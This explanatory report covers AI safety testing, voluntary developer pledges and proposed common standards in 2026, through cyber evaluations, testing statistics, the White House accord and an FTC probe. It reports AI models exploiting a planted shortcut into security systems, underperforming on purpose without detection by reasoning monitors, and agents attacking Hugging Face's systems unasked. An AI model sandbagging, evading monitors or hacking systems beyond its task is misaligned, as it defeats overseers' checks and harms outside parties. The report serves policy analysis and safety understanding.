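# Voluntary AI safety commitments and binding common standards for safety testing

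## How AI models are tested for danger, and what a common standard would fix

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to act on the results. A binding common standard would require the same tests, run in the same way, for every developer, and would penalize breaches. No such standard applies to all developers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary in early 2026, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

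The promises and the laws mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Examples from 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing essays and computer programs, answering questions about chemistry, and carrying out long tasks as an "agent", using software tools without a person directing each step. These abilities come from training on very large amounts of data. The developer doesn't build them in one by one, and learns what they are largely by testing.

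A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example of each. To measure ability, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra try to break into a well-protected web browser. To measure tendency, it gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut, a way into the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to use the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. To measure safeguards, OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, and Sol refused 59%.

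### Which dangers, and who tests for them

Developers set out what they test for in a safety framework, a published document that names the risks, the thresholds and what the company does when a model reaches one. A threshold is a test result that requires a response, such as stronger safeguards or no release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company frameworks that existed in December 2025. Eleven of the companies named biological or chemical weapons as a risk category, and ten named cyberattack. Six named AI research done by AI, because they worry that a model able to do an expert's research could speed up the development of even more capable models.

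Beyond these, the lists differ. xAI and the Korean company Naver included loss of control, meaning a model acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included manipulation of people. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, included a model copying itself from server to server. Cohere had no entry for weapons of mass destruction and listed malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

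Developers do most of the testing themselves. They have the model first, and they can switch off its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles results from its first two years. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

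CAISI works through agreements with developers. It signed three in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that August but had still not released it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

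The remaining testers are outside groups. METR is a research non-profit best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI models can complete alone. Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability, and the non-profit SecureBio tests biological knowledge. While a model exists only on its developer's computers, these groups and governments all need the developer's permission to test it. That changes once the model is released. AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, one week after its release.

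### One evaluation, from threat model to release

OpenAI's cyber evaluation of GPT-6 Astra is a good case to follow from start to finish because Astra was the first model the company placed at its highest level of cyber danger, and the company described the steps in unusual detail.

Such an evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes three catastrophic cases: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each case, OpenAI asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It also considered whether the model might break into something without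 permission, with no attacker involved.

The threshold came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that such a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. For cyber, a model is Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day exploits" in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit is a technique for breaking in through a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.

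No single test measures whether a model meets that definition, so OpenAI used stand-ins. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript programs. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty source code, a short description and the patch that later fixed it. It must then progress from triggering the flaw to being able to run any code on the machine (arbitrary code execution). The benchmark scores 16 achievements along the way. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and counted an achievement if any attempt reached it. A single full success earned full marks.

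Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI distrusted the figure because the flaws were old enough that they could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in by exploiting a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. OpenAI also ran ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges with a stricter rule that gives credit only for full code execution through the intended flaw. AI agents working on ExploitGym had earlier compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. For Astra, OpenAI used a version that stays offline throughout.

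The most direct evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools, web access and a single goal. The model could run up to 64 subagents, additional AI workers that handle parts of the job in parallel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

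Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class. This difference between the two testers' results matters because OpenAI's Critical level is about hardened systems. It may come from the choice of targets, the hours and subagents that each tester allowed, or the lack of a shared definition of "hardened".

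On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged them sufficient. The company released Astra on 3 September with a monitoring system that can halt suspicious activity, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had written the threshold, chosen most of the tests, judged the results and decided how to respond.

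### The choices that a full standard must settle

A common standard is one specification of tests, methods and reporting that is the same for every developer. Whoever writes one has to settle at least these points:

1. The danger: which harm, caused by whom and by what route.
2. The tasks: which exercises stand in for the harm.
3. The model version: which stage of training, and whether the safeguards are on or off.
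4. Elicitation: how much effort the testers make to bring out what the model can do, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training.
5. Scoring and uncertainty: what counts as a success, how to combine several attempts, and how to treat the margin of error.
6. The threshold: the result at which something must follow.
7. The tester: the developer, a government institute or an outside firm, and who selects it.
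8. Reporting: what the tester discloses, to whom and when.
9. The consequence: stronger safeguards, limited access, delay or no release.

METR's collection of company frameworks shows that two companies can both promise to test for "biological weapons" and still set different thresholds for danger. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI, and the extra harm must be on a severe scale. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to a medium-skilled person, meaning someone with a scientific or technical education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's novice, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", could fit either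 of Microsoft's categories. Different companies could therefore rate the same model at different levels, even with the same test results.

How dangerous a model appears can depend heavily on which tasks it is given. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a "cyber range", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The range is also an incomplete test, because it has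 no defenders and does not penalise an attacker for setting off an alarm.

Test tasks also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it had used to assess High cyber capability, because its models now solve nearly everything in them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years are exhausted in months. Opponents of binding standards emphasize how quickly tests become outdated.

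Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was the most capable model at cyber tasks it had evaluated. Fable 5 performed about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because filters in Fable 5 detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so a test with the filters on measures the filters. The stage of training matters as well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes tests of two checkpoints, or saved stages of training, that were both called Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, including one that no model had finished before.

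AISI's work is also the best evidence on elicitation. In its main set of cyber tasks, AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. This keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that the limit leads it to understate what models can do. The six longest tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit, and when AISI lifted the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that a larger budget would probably improve performance further, so there is no natural stopping point at which a tester can be sure of having seen everything a model can do.

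A model may also underperform on a test on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations and found that the model could do so without being caught by the monitors that read its reasoning.

The scoring method can change a test's results considerably. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, and either number fairly describes the outcome. On a biology test about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. Even on ExploitBench, where the tasks are public and fixed, OpenAI changed its scoring metric and testing equipment between two system cards, which raised scores slightly.

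Numerical thresholds also depend on judgment. For one of its newest biology tests, in which a model predicts how mutations change a protein's activity, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 on a scale of accuracy. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI chose 0.60 through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It described setting the threshold as difficult and expects to revise its thresholds as it learns more. Another company that consulted different experts could choose a different number.

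Reporting rules must allow some secrecy. OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because criminals could use the details until the makers fix the flaws. Readers therefore cannot judge how hardened the targets were, and Irregular's results differ from OpenAI's on that point. A standard could require companies to send the full details to a government institute and publish a shorter version.

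The consequences of testing also vary between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each acted within their own rules but made different decisions. When Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be a large step up in capability, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI publicly released a model it had declared Critical, but with heavier safeguards.

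### How two honest testers can reach opposite verdicts

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model has a 4% chance of succeeding at a certain hacking task on each attempt. Companies A and B both test it, and both companies' safety frameworks classify the model as dangerous if it succeeds at least once in 50% or more of test runs. A test run consists of 10 attempts at company A and 50 at company B.

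If the attempts are independent, the chance that a model with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, that is, one minus the chance that it fails every time. With *p* = 0.04:

- Company A, 10 attempts: 1 − 0.96^10 = 33.5%
- Company B, 50 attempts: 1 − 0.96^50 = 87%

Company A finds the model well under the 50% threshold and releases it, while Company B finds it far over the threshold and does not. Both tested the same model on the same task, and neither cheated, but they allowed different numbers of attempts. The figure is 48% with 16 attempts and just over 50% with 17, so a single extra attempt can change the result.

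Which company is right depends on the attacker. An attacker who can easily keep trying without being detected is in company B's position, or one that is worse for the defender. If the first failure would expose the attacker, they have only one attempt and a 4% chance of success. The number of attempts is therefore part of the threat model, and a standard that set the threshold but let each company choose the number of attempts would not fix much.

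The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose that the 4% is an average over 25 tasks, of which the model always solves one and never solves the other 24. The model then solves 4% of the tasks whether it gets 10 attempts or 50. To distinguish this case from one in which attempts are independent, a reader needs the result of every attempt at every task, which is a reason to set the rules for reporting and scoring together.

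Small samples also make scores imprecise. Suppose a model succeeds at 10 of 20 tasks, a score of 50%. If the tasks are a random sample of many similar ones, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 30% to 70%. The test therefore cannot show whether the model is above or below a 50% threshold. With 100 successes on 200 tasks, the interval narrows to about 43% to 57%, but tasks that take an expert a full day to solve are expensive to build, and AISI has only six that take eight hours or more. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the cyber range, which by the same calculation gives an interval from about 2% to 40%.

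A standard would have to specify which end of the interval to compare with the threshold for danger. Under a cautious rule, a model would be considered dangerous if the upper end reached 50%, which takes 6 successes out of 20. Under a lenient rule, the lower end would have to reach 50%, which takes 15. Government testers at least report the intervals. In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) gave 95% intervals for its estimates and wrote that the model "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities among open-weight models, which anyone can download.

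### "Common" and "binding" are separate properties

People who call for "mandatory standards" often don't distinguish between making the rules the same for everybody and requiring companies to follow them. A binding rule is one that a company must follow whether or not it agreed to it, with a penalty for breach, but it may still let each company write its own tests. The table has one example of each combination.

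| | Each company sets its own tests and thresholds | One specification for every company |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | ExploitBench, a shared public benchmark |
| Binding | California's Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers follow their own frameworks | A compulsory crash test for new cars |

OpenAI's framework is voluntary in origin and particular to OpenAI, which wrote the two levels and can rewrite them.

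ExploitBench is a common test, but no one is required to use it. OpenAI reports results on it, as does Anthropic (2026) in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and AISI and CAISI used it to test Kimi K3. The supply of shared benchmarks and guidance is growing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the data company Scale AI worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. It also reports that Scale AI has run about 30 frontier models on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has issued guidance for its field in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A benchmark by itself sets only the tasks and part of the scoring. Whoever runs it still decides the number of attempts, the threshold and what follows from the result.

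California's law, by contrast, is binding but lets each developer set its own thresholds. In the text that METR reproduces, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore holds a company with loose thresholds to a lower standard than a rival with strict ones. The obligation is still real enough that in May OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

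People usually compare a common, binding rule to car safety standards. The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, according to an Associated Press story in Independent en Español. In a compulsory crash test, the speed, the barrier, the dummies and the permitted injuries are the same for every manufacturer, and a car that does not meet the standard may not go on sale. Someone other than the carmaker decides nearly every item on the list of nine. The comparison is limited because a crash test puts the car through the event that the rule is about, while a frontier model is tested on a stand-in for the system that people want to protect. A frontier model can also sometimes tell that it is in a test, which a car cannot do.

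## What a voluntary commitment is, and what the main ones say

A safety commitment is voluntary if the company was free not to make it. AI developers have made many such commitments since 2023, from promising to hire an auditor by a certain date to agreeing that AI should serve people and the environment. To compare them, it helps to ask which companies each one covers, what those companies must do and by when, how anyone can tell whether they did it, and what happens if they fail.

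| Pledge | Whom it binds | What they promised | By when | Proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | To test new models before release, using outsiders as well as staff, and to protect models from theft | At each major release | Public reports on new models | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | To publish a safety framework with thresholds, and to hold back a model whose risks stay above them | Early 2025 | The published framework | None |
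| US pre-release access scheme, June 2026, and the CAISI agreements | Developers that opt in; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May | To let the government test their most capable models | Up to 30 days before release | The government's own tests | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | To set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Reports to the board committee, with no duty to publish | None |
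| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No company formally signed | To follow ten broad principles | No date | No reporting | None |

"None" in the last column means that the pledge itself contains no penalty. A company that breaks the pledge may still face a penalty under American law against deceptive business practices.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden's administration brokered the earliest of these commitments in July and September 2023, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The seven companies that signed in July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to "red-team" new models before release, meaning people inside and outside the company would try to get a model to do harm. They also promised to protect the files that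 make up a trained model and to publish reports on each major new model's capabilities and limitations. The commitments did not set a minimum amount of testing or specify any result that would stop a release.

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, according to the British government's announcement, reproduced in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework describing the severe risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before an AI summit in France in early 2025.

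No other pledge in the table includes a promise to withhold a model. The strength of that promise depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds in METR's collection of frameworks differ enough that two companies can both keep the promise even if one releases a model that the other would withhold.

The Seoul list extended well beyond the United States and included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France. It did not include Nvidia or Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

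### The access scheme of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the NPR story *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026). The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws led the administration, which had sought to minimize regulation, to back some safety measures.

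A participating developer first asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with two other cybersecurity offices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If the model qualifies, the developer gives government agencies access before any other outside partner, and the agencies help choose those partners. The order gave officials 60 days to design this process. The resulting testing framework was still unreleased in September.

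This pledge comes closest of the five to a common test, because one benchmark would apply to every developer that volunteers. It is still far from a full standard. The benchmark covers only hacking, and outsiders cannot examine it. It is meant to decide which models the government should look at and doesn't settle which results are acceptable. The order also rules out any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. Under the order, a developer could hand over a model, hear that the results are worrying, and release it anyway.

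Some of the companies had a say in how much they would volunteer for. An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with each model, and Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, attributes the change to phone calls to Trump from Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Industry executives had wanted about two weeks and national security officials the full 90 days, though OpenAI also supported the longer version.

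### The agent incidents that preceded the accord

The June order was mainly about what people might do with a capable model. Over the following months, attention shifted to what AI agents had done without anyone asking them to.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The models had been working on the ExploitGym challenges. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said the models had accessed only public information and had not compromised government systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face attack the most serious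 unexpected behavior the company had seen.

Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns the same week Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House.

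### What the six companies signed

The accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and "super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". According to press reports summarized in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text.

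The core of the document is four "layers" of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the wording, which comes to this:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and after release. (Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developer intended.) The text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to cover. The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
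2. **An internal team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal staff and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

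The wording on unintended hacking closely fits the summer's incidents. An article in the National Law Review points out that the rest resembles arrangements banks and listed companies have used for years. Those arrangements are meant to keep managers from being the only judges of whether their own controls work.

Trump signed alongside Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Many others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and two executives of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon matter most here because both build AI models and signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. Microsoft also has a testing agreement with CAISI. But neither company has promised to hire an auditor under the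 accord.

The signatories said that legislation might eventually be appropriate: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They also said they were committed to the steps whether or not the law came to require them. Crowell & Moring reads the quoted sentence as stopping short of support for legislation now. The National Law Review article treats it as potentially the most important line in the document, because Congress could keep the four layers and add minimum rules on auditors' independence, testing methods and reporting. Both readings are fair because the sentence makes no commitment.

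A full standard has to settle nine choices, and the accord makes a start on two of them. It names some dangers and provides for an outside tester. The dangers are only examples, and they do not include the automation of AI research, which several company frameworks cover. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord lists no qualifications that the auditor must have. The companies agreed to nothing specific on the tasks, the model version, elicitation, scoring or thresholds. An auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one has to publish them. The company must remedy a bad finding, but the accord does not mention delaying or cancelling a release.

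How much of this was new also varied by company. The signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, according to an Associated Press story on WSVN, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. OpenAI, for example, already had an internal safety committee and had used Irregular as an outside tester. The accord added the same four-part structure for all six companies, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker.

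The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This part of the accord could in time produce a common standard, though the companies themselves would write it.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The signed text contained no dates. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December, its members met the six companies and set deadlines, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

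By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety"
- announce how and when it will introduce its internal controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have "minimum internal standards" for those controls
- "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance with the accord.

On 1 January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than the September text offered. But Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline is for hiring, and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. An auditor who starts on 31 December will also begin a month before the company must have any standards for its controls. The board committee may then meet to review compliance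 when the auditor has worked for only a few weeks, and possibly before there is an audit report.

The wording also leaves the auditor's job unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The White House statement in December described someone who monitors "model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. A company could hire someone to do either job and say that it had met the deadline.

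Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards." Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different documents, and using the same term for all of them would obscure the differences. The announcement does not oblige the companies to publish the documents or show them to one another.

Accounts also differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the deadlines binding, but added that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan described the pledges as still voluntary, which is the better description because neither the accord nor the White House statement contains a penalty. The task force could still apply some pressure by naming the companies that had complied in its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which it must give Trump within 120 days of its creation,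 around 1 February 2027.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is also the least specific. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on shared principles. People from the companies, governments and universities then held confidential talks, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that ran the talks, published ten principles on 4 December.

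Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent "by design", and people must stay in control of it. Humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. The principles also call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line on liability: developers and those who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

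These principles do not specify which tests a developer should run. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reported from the launch that the stated aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the document but said it was up to engineers to put it into practice, by testing, verifying and monitoring systems and by making clear who is accountable at each stage.

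It is unclear who made the promise. LaCasse listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none had formally signed. Royal sources cited the companies' role in the drafting and their presence at the launch as signs of voluntary support. Microsoft and Amazon, which had stayed out of the White House accord, both sent representatives. The companies risked little by supporting the principles, since a promise this general is hard to break.

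### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. Lawyers would say it creates no legal duty of its own. But a company that voluntarily makes a promise can still face legal trouble for breaking it. For example, a shop that advertises free returns may not refuse them to a customer who relied on the advertisement, even if no law required it to offer them.

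In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices such promises under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive.

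Facebook is the best-known example of how this works. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking promises about users' privacy, including promises that no specific law had required. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 the FTC found that it had violated the order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. A first broken promise usually leads to an order, and large fines come if the company breaks that order. An AI developer that broke a safety pledge for the first time would therefore probably face an order, as Facebook did in 2011, rather than a large fine.

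The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a strength of the accord is that the companies' public commitments give the FTC a way to punish them if they fail to deliver, without any new regulation. The accord's text offers some support for this argument. It states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. That statement would make it harder for a company to argue later that its promise was never meant to influence customers.

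Some of the promises would be much easier to enforce than others. If a company announced in January that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC could prove the statement false. A promise of "robust" internal controls would be harder to enforce. Cato itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust, and the accord does not specify one. A company that "aims" to convene its board committee by 31 January does not break its word by missing the date, provided that it really tried to meet it. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their pledges vague, and it can do nothing about a developer that made no pledge, or one that promised very little and delivered it. It also protects consumers from false claims about safety, which is not the same as protecting the public from an unsafe model.

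On 30 September, the day after the White House meeting, Reuters reported that the FTC was opening a broad investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Its source said the agency planned to issue formal demands for information and compel testimony from executives, including at METR (CNA, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*). A senior FTC official confirmed the investigation to ABC News and said it concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

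The investigation did not begin as a way to enforce the accord. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson launched it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Reuters source, and the New York Post reported that it had been under way for months. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but gave no details, and as of 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith. The investigation shows that the FTC considers AI developers' conduct to be within its authority, but it doesn't yet show that a broken safety pledge will lead to a case.

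Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting at which the companies accepted their deadlines. He would decide whether to pursue a company for breaking the accord, and he has helped set its terms. He will know exactly what the companies promised, but he may also have an interest in the accord looking like a success.

If most leading developers hire external auditors, courts may also come to treat auditing as the normal standard of care. A developer that skipped it, even one that never signed the accord, could then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. Cato raises this possibility but notes that it would have to be settled through litigation, which takes time. Until then, a new developer would not know whether the accord applied to it.

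A company can also formally refuse a voluntary commitment, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. But the federal government is a large customer with other powers over the industry. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, warned that the government could use its role in choosing early-access partners under the June order against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's decision came before the access scheme existed, so it is not evidence that anyone forced Anthropic to join, but it does give a company reason to consider what might happen if it refuses.

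Cato has a related worry about enforcement. The accord describes what the companies must do but not what the government may do to them. It does not settle whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or whether sanctions could go beyond fines to measures such as export controls. A statute would normally define the offense, the penalty and the right of appeal. Without one, officials have wide discretion and may treat a company more harshly than a law would have allowed.

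Signing can create legal risks even for a company that keeps every promise. Antitrust law prohibits many agreements that restrict competition, so competitors who meet to agree on how they will run their businesses may violate it. Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise this concern. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to "pace" the development of AI.

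## Whether companies have kept their commitments

Judging whether a company kept a safety commitment requires knowing whether it published what it promised to publish, whether the published text is specific enough that the company could break it, and whether the company did what the text says. There is good evidence about what companies have published and some about how specific it is. There is very little about whether they followed it, because the records that would show this are inside the companies.

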